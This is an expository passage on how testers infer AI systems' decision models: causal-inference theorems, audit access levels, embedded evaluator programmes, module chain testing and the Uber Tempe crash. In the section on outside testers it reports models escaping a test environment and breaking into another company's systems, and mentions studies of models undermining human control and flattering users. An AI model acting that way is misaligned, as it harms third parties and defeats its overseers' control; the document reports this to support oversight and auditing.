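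Two other theorems deal with the system's beliefs about fairness and harm. On one definition, a decision is fair if the same person would have done equally well had they belonged to a different group. A tester can never establish from behaviour whether the system's world model rates its decisions as fair, or even close to fair. Behaviour reveals more about the system's beliefs about harm. Treatment 0 cures 40% of the original patients, so the system cannot believe that more than 40% of them would be worse off with treatment 1.

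### When the assumptions are loosened

Real systems have imperfect models of their training environment and do not always choose the best option. Bellot and colleagues relax their assumptions one at a time to see how much less a tester can infer from a system's choices.

If the system's probabilities may be slightly wrong, more world models fit the record. For the medical system, up to 10% of the probability is allowed to be in the wrong place. Trying random distributions within this margin gives limits of −0.55 and −0.88, instead of −0.4 and −0.8. Direct calculation gives slightly wider limits of −0.6 and −0.9, because a random search rarely hits the worst case.

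If the system reliably detects only large differences in utility, the tester has to show that the gap is above some threshold, not just above zero.

The problem is more serious if the system has learned to pursue a proxy, something that usually accompanies recovery but isn't the same thing. If the proxy is present in at least 90% of recoveries, the limits become −0.64 and −0.82. If the tester knows nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery, both limits fall to −1, and the tester can't infer anything from the record about choices in the new environment.

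Knowing the causal structure helps the tester predict the system's choices. Suppose both the tester and the system know that no hidden factor influences both blood pressure and recovery. Then patients whose *Z* is fixed at 1 will do as well as those whose *Z* was naturally 1. In the latter group, treatment 1 cured every patient who received it and treatment 0 cured half, so the system will choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that a measured variable accounts for any such hidden influence, and show that this also tightens the limits.

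The theorems count every world model that fits the data, however contrived. Training may well favour simple models, and a tester who knew which models it favours could predict much more. But this is an extra assumption about training, and the record from one environment can't confirm it, because simple and contrived models fit that record equally well.

### Recovering a causal model from switches

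A tester can learn far more by watching the system adapt to changes. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers a system that must make a good decision after each of many interventions and is told which one has been applied. An intervention may fix a variable at a value or transform it, for example by swapping 0 and 1. It may also hide some of the system's inputs, or apply one of several changes at random with stated probabilities. The tester knows how the system's decisions are scored.

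Consider a system that guesses whether a road is icy. It scores one point if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, and it sees neither the road nor the weather. The tester can recover what it assumes about frost and ice as follows:

1. The tester sets frost to "present" and asks for a decision. The system answers "icy".
2. From the scoring rule, the tester finds a situation in which the other answer is certainly best. A heated road that is always clear will do.
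3. The tester mixes the two. With probability *q* there is frost, and otherwise the road is heated. The tester tries many values of *q* and finds that the system switches from "clear" to "icy" at *q* = 0.625.
4. At the switch, both answers must have the same expected score, so the chance of ice in the mixture is one half. Ice occurs only in the frosty part, so the chance of ice after frost is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.
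5. The tester repeats the procedure with frost set to "absent", this time mixing in a road that is certainly icy. If the chance of ice comes out as 0.1, frost is a cause of ice in the recovered model.

In general, let *K* be the known difference in utility between two decisions in the situation from step 2, and *G* the unknown difference under the intervention from step 1. At the switch, *qG* + (1 − *q*)*K* = 0, so *G* = −*K*(1 − *q*)/*q*. The tester then calculates the probability from *G* and the scoring rule. With more variables, the tester leaves one free at a time and fixes the rest, starting with the variables that directly affect the score and working back through their causes.

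If a system makes the best decision after every intervention, we can use its choices to recover the exact causal graph and probabilities for everything that influences the score. Rare exceptions include a variable that changes how widely results vary but not their average.

For an imperfect system, the accuracy of the recovered probabilities depends on the system's regret, the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. If the regret never exceeds a small amount δ, the errors grow in proportion to δ. In the ice example, a system that may lose up to 0.05 points could switch anywhere between *q* = 0.594 and 0.656. A tester who assumed it was perfect would then estimate the chance of ice after frost to be somewhere between 0.76 and 0.84. With imperfect systems, the method can miss weak causal links, but it does not add false ones.

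Richens and Everitt tried a version of the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a choice between two options and two hidden variables. The recovered models became less accurate as regret increased, but even with fairly high regret the tester identified the causal structure much more accurately than by guessing.

The theorem applies only when the decision does not change the variables that determine its score. For example, guessing that a road is icy does not make it icy. The theorem therefore covers tasks such as classifying images or predicting prices, but not driving, where each action affects what happens next. Richens and Everitt expect that the proof could extend to such cases.

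A system that works in only one set of conditions need not have a causal model. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets colder, the thermostat runs the air conditioner more, which makes the room colder still. To keep working after such rewirings, the thermostat would have to keep track of how its output affects the temperature.

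### Recovering probabilities from goals

Testers can also vary the goals while keeping the environment fixed. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study a system that accepts instructions such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher". The environment has a finite number of states, and the system can observe its current state and get from any state to any other. The tester wants to find the transition probabilities, the chances of each next state after each action.

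Suppose a robot can push a door, which opens with some probability on each push. The tester gives the robot the goal that, in ten pushes, the door opens either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The robot has to choose which half to pursue, and its actions show its choice. It cannot influence the door except by pushing, so a good robot will pick whichever half is more likely to come true.

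The tester then raises *r* from 0 to 10. If the door opens 70% of the time, there is a 65% chance of more than six openings, so at *r* = 6 the robot chooses "more than six". At *r* = 7 it switches to "at most seven", because that has a 62% chance. The tester concludes that the probability is about 7/10. Any value between about 0.65 and 0.74 would have produced the same switch, and more pushes would narrow that range.

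The length of these tasks limits the accuracy of the result. Let *n* be the largest number of successive sub-goals that the system can handle, and suppose that it achieves every goal at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible system. If the true transition probability is *P*, the error in the recovered value is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

For *P* = 0.5, *n* = 51 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.105. The error is similar, 0.1, for a system that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9) on goals with 501 steps. The absolute error is also small for rare events, but it can be large compared with their probability, so a competent system may contain little information about unlikely outcomes.

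Richens and colleagues prove that an observer cannot infer any transition probabilities from the choices of a system that only ever tries to reach a desired state in its next step. Such a system needs to know which action is most likely to reach that state, but not how likely it is to do so. Even perfect choices are therefore compatible with any value of a given transition probability.

One experiment tested a simplified procedure on a system in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The system was trained on records of random actions, and longer records let it handle longer goals. At every goal length it failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption and voids its guarantee. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*. At least in an environment this small, the system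 only had to be competent on most goals for the procedure to work.

### Why the results are compatible

The theorems assume different evidence, and they ask the system to be competent at different things.

| | Choices the tester sees | Where the system must do well | What the tester recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellot and colleagues | Those made in training environments | The same environments | Limits on its preferences after a change |
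| Richens and Everitt | Those made after every intervention of certain kinds | After all of those interventions | A causal model of what affects the score |
| Richens and colleagues | Those made for many multi-step goals | On those goals, in one environment | The chance of each next state |

In the medical example, the tester could end the uncertainty by asking the system what it would prescribe to patients on the second drug, since it would choose treatment 1 under model A and treatment 0 under model B. The tester could also mix that situation with one where the utilities are known and find the mixture at which the system's choice switches, which would give the size of the preference gap. Behaviour can therefore reveal a great deal if the tester observes it under the right changes, but even a long record of ordinary use may contain none of those changes.

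The positive results require the tester to assume that the system performs well after interventions or on long goals, which is often what the tester is trying to find out. The car that detects only rises in the ground has enormous regret beside a cliff, so the theorem of Richens and Everitt does not apply to it. Where the assumption holds, the recovered model also predicts good decisions for other scoring rules and for more complicated changes than those in the tests.

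Both extraction theorems recover the true environment, because a competent system's choices have to fit that environment. Testers are often more interested in the system's mistakes. Richens and colleagues offer a variant in which the system only has to do well as judged by its own world model. The same procedure recovers that world model, including its errors. The tester has to assume that the system has a world model and acts on it fairly consistently. This assumption is easier to accept for a program that plans ahead than for one that reacts from moment to moment.

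Transition probabilities also leave out some causal relationships that testers care about. If two features of the environment change at the same moment, the probabilities usually do not show whether one causes the other. A system can therefore pursue every goal perfectly in one environment without knowing what would happen if someone changed only one of the features.

### Beliefs and goals together

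Both extraction procedures take the system's goal as given. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the goal from the system's behaviour and a known environment. Either way, the tester needs to know either the goal or the environment to recover the other.

In the ice example, the switch at *q* = 0.625 implied a 0.8 chance of ice after frost because both correct answers were worth one point. If the system had instead learned to value a correct "icy" twice as much as a correct "clear", it would be indifferent between the two answers when the chance of ice in the mixture was one third. The same switch would then imply only a 0.53 chance of ice after frost. The tester cannot tell from the switch alone which explanation is right.

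In this case the tester can get around the problem by creating ice directly with a stated probability, without involving frost, and finding the probability at which the system switches its answer. If it switches at one half, it values the two answers equally. If it switches at one third, it values "icy" twice as much. This works only if the system accepts the stated probabilities and maximises its expected score. The statistician Leonard Savage proved more generally that both beliefs and utilities can be recovered from choices that obey strict axioms of rationality. Richens and colleagues point out that most current AI systems do not satisfy such axioms.

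Without assumptions of this sort, recovering both a system's goals and its beliefs from its choices is impossible even in principle. Levine credits this result to a 2018 paper by Armstrong and Mindermann. A system that tries to raise a score, and believes that a red button raises it, will press the button. So will a system that tries to lower the score and believes that the button lowers it. If the two systems hold opposite beliefs about how each action affects the score, they make the same choice in every situation, and further trials cannot tell them apart.

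Which explanation is correct may not matter to a tester who only wants to predict choices, since both give the same predictions. It matters when somebody tries to correct the system. Suppose a medical system keeps prescribing treatment 1. It may falsely believe that the treatment cures more patients, or it may have learned to pursue a laboratory reading that the treatment improves. Accurate data on recoveries should change its choices in the first case but not in the second.

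### What was still open in 2026

The procedure of Richens and Everitt assumes that the tester can learn the system's exact policy after each intervention. In practice, each experiment shows the tester a single action, and a system that chooses partly at random may act differently the next time. In September 2026, Levine listed as an open problem how many of these single-action experiments a tester needs to recover the causal graph and to estimate the probabilities within a chosen error. The answer should also show how that number grows with the system's regret. Levine suggests starting with two variables, where mathematicians can compute exactly which models fit the observations.

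The theorem's interventions change the environment itself, and the system has to know about them. Levine describes interventions on a system's inputs, or on the values computed inside its network, as harder cases. It is also unclear how much a tester can recover from a system that adapts to only some interventions. Richens and Everitt expect the tester to recover a partial causal model.

Richens and colleagues leave open what happens when a goal-pursuing system cannot observe the full state of its environment. This is normal for a car in traffic, which cannot detect what is behind a parked lorry. They also call for procedures that work at larger scale, since their experiment had only 20 states.

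## Deciding what the model must predict and which access is needed

Testers can't learn everything about how a system decides, so they have to choose in advance what to predict. They also need a list of features that might drive its decisions. Both affect how much access they need, and the system's owner may not want to give it.

Suppose a company uses a language model to rank applicants for a bookkeeping job. The model reads every CV and cover letter, and a recruiter interviews the top five. Testing this model is simpler than testing a self-driving car because its only input is text, but the preparation is much the same.

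### From the job to a prediction

Porter and colleagues recommend breaking a system's mission down into tasks and sub-tasks, in more detail if the system is early in its development. The hiring job has four tasks:

1. Decide what the company wants in a bookkeeper and how much each quality counts.
2. Find the relevant facts in each application.
3. Put the applicants in order.
4. Interview the top five and hire one.

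Testers then mark which decisions the machine makes. The model finds the facts and ranks the applicants, while people interview and hire. The model may also help set the criteria. If the company asks for "experience and good qualifications" without saying which counts for more, the model has to decide how much weight to give each.

For each task, testers need to define an appropriate decision. Once they have decided how precise the model's fact-finding must be, they can check it against the documents. For example, "works in finance" is true of a chartered accountant but too vague to be useful here. Some errors are also worse than others. Porter and colleagues point out that on most missions it is worse to mistake an ally for an enemy than to get the ally's sex wrong.

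An appropriate ranking is harder to define because nobody has a list of the applicants in the correct order. Porter and colleagues advise "extreme caution" when testers treat a subjective judgement as the truth. The company could wait to see how the new bookkeeper performs, but performance depends on much more than the ranking. Porter and colleagues suggest measuring intermediate results, just as yards gained are a better measure of a single play in American football than the final result. Here, the interviewers could record whether each of the five was qualified. Testers can also set requirements that do not depend on a correct order. For example, the ranking should stay the same if an applicant changes only their name.

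What the model must predict also depends on who will use it. According to Porter and colleagues, a tester who wants to fill the gaps between test results needs a different decision model from a soldier who must quickly judge whether a system is broadly safe to use. In the hiring case, the developer wants to know which task goes wrong, and the recruiter wants to know which applications to read by hand. A regulator may only want to know whether the AI system treats men and women differently.

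A testable prediction includes the range of cases it covers and the error it permits. One example is "for bookkeeping applications in English, changing one applicant's name changes who is in the top five at most 1% of the time". By the 3/*n* rule, testers could support this with 95% confidence if they changed a name in 300 randomly chosen sets of applications and the top five never changed. The prediction should also specify the version of the system, because a decision model may soon be out of date if the system keeps learning in use. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that starts to avoid brown surfaces after getting stuck on fallen branches.

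### Listing the candidate drivers

A candidate driver is a feature that might be a causal driver. Porter and colleagues would ask experts on the task which features change the right answer, and experts on the system which conditions make that answer hard to reach. A senior bookkeeper would probably mention qualifications, while a software engineer might mention CVs with complicated layouts.

These experts may not think of features that ought to be irrelevant, like the rise in the ground at the edge of the road. So testers need to add features that usually accompany the relevant ones, as well as features of presentation, such as order and wording. The table lists possible features for the hiring model.

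| Candidate driver | Why it is on the list | Confounded in ordinary applications? |
|---|---|---|
| Years of bookkeeping experience | Should matter | Yes, with age and length of CV |
| Accounting qualification | Should matter | Yes, with university and vocabulary |
| Use of the company's software | Should matter | Yes, with type of previous employer |
| Prestige of university | The company must decide whether it matters | Yes, with qualification and family income |
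| Age | Accompanies experience | Yes, with experience |
| Length of CV | Accompanies experience | Yes, with experience |
| Career break | Accompanies fewer years of work | Yes, with sex and experience |
| First name | Accompanies sex and ethnic background | Yes, with both |
| Phrases from the job advertisement | Presentation | Yes, with relevant skills |
| Place in the list of applicants | Presentation | Yes, with surname if the list is alphabetical |
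| Wording of the instructions to the model | Presentation | No, but it never varies |

If every experienced applicant last year sent a long CV, for example, the company cannot tell from its records whether the model rewards experience or length. It also cannot tell how the wording of the instructions affects the model's decisions, because it used the same wording every time.

The Department of Defense warns against defining variables too broadly or too narrowly. "Education" would be too broad here because it combines the qualification, which should matter, with the university's prestige, which perhaps should not.

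A list of features that might affect a system's decisions can quickly grow too long for testers to try every combination. For an outdoor vehicle, the Department of Defense names ten weather factors, from humidity to the angle of the sun, and adds terrain, background clutter, adversaries and teammates. Testers therefore have to start with the features that are most likely to affect the system's decisions or would do the most harm if they did. Porter and colleagues expect testers to discover some factors only by experiment, so the list should stay open to additions.

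### How the design affects the route

Porter and colleagues classify systems along two dimensions to decide how testers should obtain a decision model. One dimension runs from symbolic to sub-symbolic. The steps in a symbolic system mean something to people, as in the rule "put applicants without an accounting qualification last". A sub-symbolic system, such as a neural network, calculates with numbers that individually have no obvious meaning.

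The other dimension runs from modular to monolithic. A modular system passes information from one part to the next, so testers can examine it between parts. A monolithic system processes all its inputs together, without separate stages. Both distinctions are matters of degree, and symbolic systems tend to be modular and sub-symbolic ones monolithic.

Testers can derive a decision model of a symbolic, modular system largely from its design, but for a sub-symbolic, monolithic system they need data on its behaviour. Developers often still prefer sub-symbolic systems because these are easier to optimise and usually perform better on specific tasks.

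Many systems lie in between. The company could use one language model to fill in a form with each applicant's experience and qualifications, and another to rank the forms. If the form has no space for a name, testers know without running a trial that the ranking model cannot respond to the name directly. They still have to check the model that fills in the forms, since it might describe the same job differently depending on the applicant's name. For such systems, Porter and colleagues suggest feeding made-up inputs to each module separately and then to longer and longer chains of modules. Testing the modules only separately is not enough because errors carry over from one to the next, and modules may interact in unexpected ways.

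Much of the research on intervening inside language models came after this scheme. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to deal with the crucial failures that behavioural tests handle badly. The main routes to a decision model are as follows.

| Route | Access needed | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
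| Read the design and records | Code, documents, logs | Expert time | Too many rules to foresee how they combine |
| Vary the inputs | Queries, or control of the system's surroundings | Many realistic inputs | The real driver is not among the features varied |
| Test modules, then chains of them | Connections between modules | Instruments and made-up inputs | Errors build up or modules interact |
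| Intervene inside the network | Internal values, and the ability to change them | Specialist work and computing | The account covers only part of the process |
| Ask the system to explain itself | Queries | Low | The explanation is plausible but wrong |

Varying the inputs is much easier for a text model than for a machine that moves. Recordings may be enough to test a program that only labels images, but a drone that can't identify an object may fly closer, and a recording can't show what it would have seen from there. Testers therefore need live trials or a simulator. But they can't confirm that a simulator includes every important feature until they know which features matter to the system, which is what they wanted the simulator to help them find out. Porter and colleagues call this a catch-22.

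### When the owner refuses

Some military programmes that Porter and colleagues dealt with refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions, so the testers could not use the design. The same programmes also refused to let testers install instruments, to protect the algorithms, so the testers could not use data on the systems' behaviour either. Testers need instruments to know what a vehicle's sensors detected, but they can record exactly what text they gave a language model.

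Porter and colleagues concluded that the Pentagon needs rights to the decision software and to the data it produces. They admitted that this goes against developers' interests and that the Pentagon had lost such disputes in the past. But they thought the only alternatives were to test every situation, which is impossible, or to accept an unknown risk. A buyer probably has the best chance of getting these rights before signing the contract.

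Auditors of commercial AI have had similar disputes. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four levels of access:

- With black-box access, auditors can send queries and read the outputs. This is enough for standard test sets and for attempts to provoke failures by hand.
- With grey-box access, they also get some internal information, such as the probability that a language model gave to each possible next word.
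- With white-box access, they get the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the values it computes for each input. They can also train it further to look for hidden abilities.
- With outside-the-box access, they get information about how the developer built and uses the system, such as code, training data and the results of internal tests.

Outside-the-box information can help testers extend their list of candidate drivers. For example, if they know that an unrepresentative group of people rated a model's answers during training, they can look for that group's biases.

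### What queries can settle

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors with only black-box access have to guess which of the vast number of possible inputs to try. These auditors also cannot study the parts of a system separately, so they may be unable to tell whether a language model behaved well or a filter removed its bad answers. And a developer who knows the test questions can fix the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

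To show what white-box access adds, they consider a language model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. Auditors with black-box access can only collect examples in which the model does not do this. With white-box access, they could check whether the model's internal values distinguish conservative from liberal users. If they do not, the model has no basis for treating the two groups differently. However, an analysis may miss this information when it is present, and finding it does not prove that the model uses it.

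*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but also lists its advantages: it works for any kind of model, carries less risk for the developer than deeper access, and shows how the actual system behaves.

The level of access needed depends on the prediction. With queries alone, the company can find out whether names affect its rankings by changing the names. Queries alone cannot show that no application, however unusual, could trick the model into ranking it first. The title of Casper and colleagues' paper, "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits", is therefore too sweeping for some audits, but the paper's recommendation that auditors disclose what access they had is sound in every case.

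### Why developers refuse

Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or the model itself. Even grey-box access carries some risk, because outsiders can use the model's word probabilities to work out details of its size and design. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add that auditors who work for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another, and that supervising auditors takes up staff time. Casper and colleagues suspect that developers also fear reputational damage or legal liability if an audit finds problems.

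They respond to the security concern with precedents from other industries. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. AI developers could similarly host auditors in secure rooms, or let them run analyses on the company's servers without being able to copy the weights. Employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. These answers do little to reassure a developer who is mainly worried about what the audit will find.

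A neural network's source code reveals little about what the network learned, which is a reason to ask for the weights and training data as well as the code. While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, though it is partly right for neural networks because their code reveals so little.

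### What outside testers received in 2025 and 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that, as of January 2026, outsiders rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic documentation. They often had little time as well. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues report that two outside groups had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing often took place only shortly before release, on the finished model. Such testing could not catch problems that arose earlier, while the company was using the model internally.

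The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose three levels, combining black-, grey- or white-box access with increasing amounts of information. They match the lowest level, black-box access with minimal information, to the code's term "best practice", and suggest it for minor updates and low-risk models. Casper and colleagues had warned in 2024 that black-box audits might become the norm.

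Some developers then began letting evaluators work inside their companies. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe two early cases. In March 2026, one person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

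The heads of both companies later promised evaluators access similar to what employees have. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had started to receive it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members use company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

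In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine human control. Their access is limited, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they may explain the limits publicly. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

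NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the programme falls short of the promise.

These arrangements are for specialist evaluators investigating the developers' most serious risks. A company that rents a language model to rank bookkeepers can usually only query the model and consult its own instructions and records. If it needs to look inside a model, it can choose one whose developer has published the weights, but the training data may still be secret.

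## Obtaining a model from the system's design and records

Testers who can see how a system was built may not need experiments to find its causal drivers. The owner of the porch lamp could open the casing and look for a sensor. Larger systems are harder to read, but testers can still get much of a decision model from the design and records.

### Reading the rules

Suppose the company that needs a bookkeeper replaces its language model with three written rules:

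1. Reject anyone without an accounting qualification.
2. Treat ten years of bookkeeping experience as equivalent to a qualification.
3. Ignore experience from before a career break of more than two years.

These rules are a complete decision model, but they have the unwritten effect that career breaks matter only for applicants without a qualification. For example, the rules reject an unqualified applicant who worked for twelve years, stopped for three, and returned four years ago, because only the last four years count. This effect is easy to miss with three rules and far easier to miss with hundreds.

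Porter and colleagues treat finding the drivers and predicting the behaviour as separate tasks. Testers can find the drivers by reading a rule-based design, but they may still struggle to predict what the rules will do across the operational space. Designers also tend to write rules for particular scenarios, and other scenarios then arise. Asking experts for the missing rules has had limited success outside well-defined problems, partly because people cannot observe everything that goes into their own decisions. Porter and colleagues recommend using automated tools to run the rules through a wide range of situations, early enough for developers to fix the problems they find.

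### Testing modules in growing chains

In many systems, people can read what passes between the modules but not what happens inside them. For example, Porter and colleagues imagine a program that recognises manufactured objects from any angle. One neural network turns pixels into edges. Further modules join the edges into corners, build shapes from the corners, and group the shapes that belong to one object. The last module recognises the object from the arrangement of its shapes.

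The chain tests that they suggest for such systems, which they call cascading compositional verification, go as follows:

1. Testers trace what each module receives. If the last module receives only shapes, colour can affect it only by changing which shapes the earlier modules find.
2. They feed made-up values into each module and check the output. This is much easier than testing the whole program, because they can specify any arrangement of shapes without having to photograph a real object.
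3. They build chains from the back. They test the last module alone, then the last two together, and so on until the chain starts at the pixels.
4. They also build chains from the front, starting with the edge finder and adding one module at a time.

Building the chain from the back lets testers find out which errors change the final decision, because the chain always ends there. If they build it from the front, they start from real images and can see which errors actually occur.

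If testers stopped after step 2, they would know only how each module handles the inputs they invented. The real output of the previous module may contain mistakes they did not imagine. Modules may also feed information back to earlier ones, or respond differently to the same input on different occasions. Porter and colleagues let each programme decide how thoroughly to test the chains, depending on the risk it can accept.

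### How errors accumulate

Suppose a car has one module that identifies objects, one that predicts where they will go, and one that chooses how to steer and brake. In separate tests they are right 98%, 95% and 97% of the time. If we count a decision as right only when all three modules are right, the result depends on how their errors overlap:

- If the errors are independent, the car is right 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 = 90.3% of the time.
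- If the errors never coincide, they add up to 2% + 5% + 3% = 10%, so the car is right 90% of the time.
- If they coincide as often as possible, the other two modules fail only in cases where the prediction module also fails, and the car is right 95% of the time.

Testers who know nothing about the overlap can therefore say only that the figure lies between 90% and 95%. They can use the same reasoning to check a chain: the first two modules together should be right between 93% and 95% of the time. If they score 88% over many trials, the prediction module is probably performing worse on real input than it did on made-up input.

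This arithmetic treats every output as either right or wrong. The first module might place a cyclist half a metre from the true position, which passes its own test but causes an error in the prediction module. It might also mistake a bus for a lorry, and the car would still stop correctly. The true figure can therefore fall above or below the range.

The arithmetic also leaves out feedback. A car that brakes late gets closer to the obstacle and has less time to correct the mistake. And the percentages hold only for the mix of situations in the tests, so a module that is right 98% of the time overall may do much worse at night. According to Porter and colleagues, IDA's statisticians have a way to carry the uncertainty about each module forward to the later ones, but the problem is not fully solved.

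### The Uber crash in Tempe

The fatal Uber crash that Sparrow and colleagues cited happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The car was driving itself, with an operator at the wheel to take over if necessary, when it hit a woman pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct how the software had interpreted her.

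| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
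| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class. A vehicle's goal was to continue along its lane. An unknown object had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was crossing the road.

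The design also included the assumption that pedestrians cross at crossings. The software assigned no goal to a pedestrian anywhere else. It could still predict from someone's movement that they were crossing, but only while it continuously classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. A test of the prediction module with a steady "pedestrian" label might well have missed this weakness, which appears when the module receives the changing labels that the real classifier produced.

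Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing the road outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them for this. Anyone who compared that training with the software's list of goals could have noticed before the crash that the list didn't cover this case.

The software finally predicted that the woman would be in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding her now required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, which the software treated as an emergency. In an emergency, it delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the software sounded an alert and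 began to slow the car gradually. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. A model of the software's decisions can therefore explain only part of why the woman died.

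### Separating faulty perception from faulty choice

Without the records, investigators would have known that the car hit a pedestrian and did not brake hard, but not why. Before the NTSB published its findings, Sparrow and colleagues pointed out that the car might have mistaken her for a plastic bag, expected her to be out of the way in time, or recognised the danger and left the response to the operator.

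The records show that the sensors were working and detected her from about 350 feet away. For the next four seconds, the software's perception was at fault, because it misclassified her and predicted the wrong path. In the last 1.2 seconds, the software predicted her path correctly but chose a bad response.

Sparrow and colleagues also distinguish an incorrect world model from an incomplete one. The system's model was incorrect when it classified the woman as a vehicle, and incomplete because it had no goal for a pedestrian crossing mid-road. A more accurate classifier would not have supplied that goal.

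After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Uber made these changes together, so the simulation does not show which one mattered most.

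We can roughly estimate the delay's effect from the recorded speeds. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. It needed about 27 metres to stop at the software's braking limit. Without the delay it would still have hit her, at 17 miles per hour or more. The delay made the collision worse, but the wrong predictions had already used up the time the software had to avoid it.

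Investigators needed both the system's records and its design for this analysis. The log showed an object's label changing from "vehicle" to "unknown", but they had to know the design to understand that this change erased the object's history.

### Recording decisions

Porter and colleagues want nearly every decision system to record its own data from the start, including at least its inputs and actions. Notes by human observers are a poor substitute, because two scenes that a person would describe in the same words can differ in ways that affect the machine. Testers may need to record many internal values at first but can record fewer once they know which ones matter. They also have to protect the data, since an enemy who read it might work out how the system decides, and one who altered it might corrupt later training.

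In a modular system, testers can take a recorded failure and work backwards from the last module, changing one value at a time, until they find where the error began. With a single large neural network, it is not clear which internal values are worth recording, so some developers have tried to build networks that people can interpret.

### Networks forced through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction in two stages. In a model that identifies birds, the first stage might estimate concepts such as whether the bird has a red breast, a hooked beak and striped wings. The second stage, usually a weighted sum, picks the species from those estimates alone. If this works as intended, the second stage is a readable decision model, and a user can correct a wrong estimate and see how the answer changes.

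However, the estimates can carry more information than their names suggest, which researchers call leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that classifies people as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in its value for "young". This is possible because the value is a number rather than a yes or no. Suppose the first stage outputs 0.91 for young people with the team's name on their shirts and 0.93 for other young people. The second stage can use this difference to detect the team's name, even though both values mean "young".

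Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, measure leakage with a score from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025). For each concept, the score is

max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*, *y*) − *I*(*c*, *y*)] / *H*(*y*)).

Here *I*(*ĉ*, *y*) is how much information the model's estimate of the concept gives about the correct answer *y*, *I*(*c*, *y*) is how much the true concept gives, and *H*(*y*) is the total uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the answer is a person's sex, the concept is being young, half the people are male, and being young is unrelated to sex. If the model's estimate is always 0.91 for men and 0.93 for women, the answer can be read from the estimate, and the score is (1 − 0)/1 = 1. If the model rounds both numbers to "yes", the score is 0.

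Alshami and colleagues found that models whose concepts are rounded to yes or no leak less but are harder to train and often perform worse at the task. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that a popular alternative, which represents each concept with a list of numbers to regain accuracy, tends to leak more.

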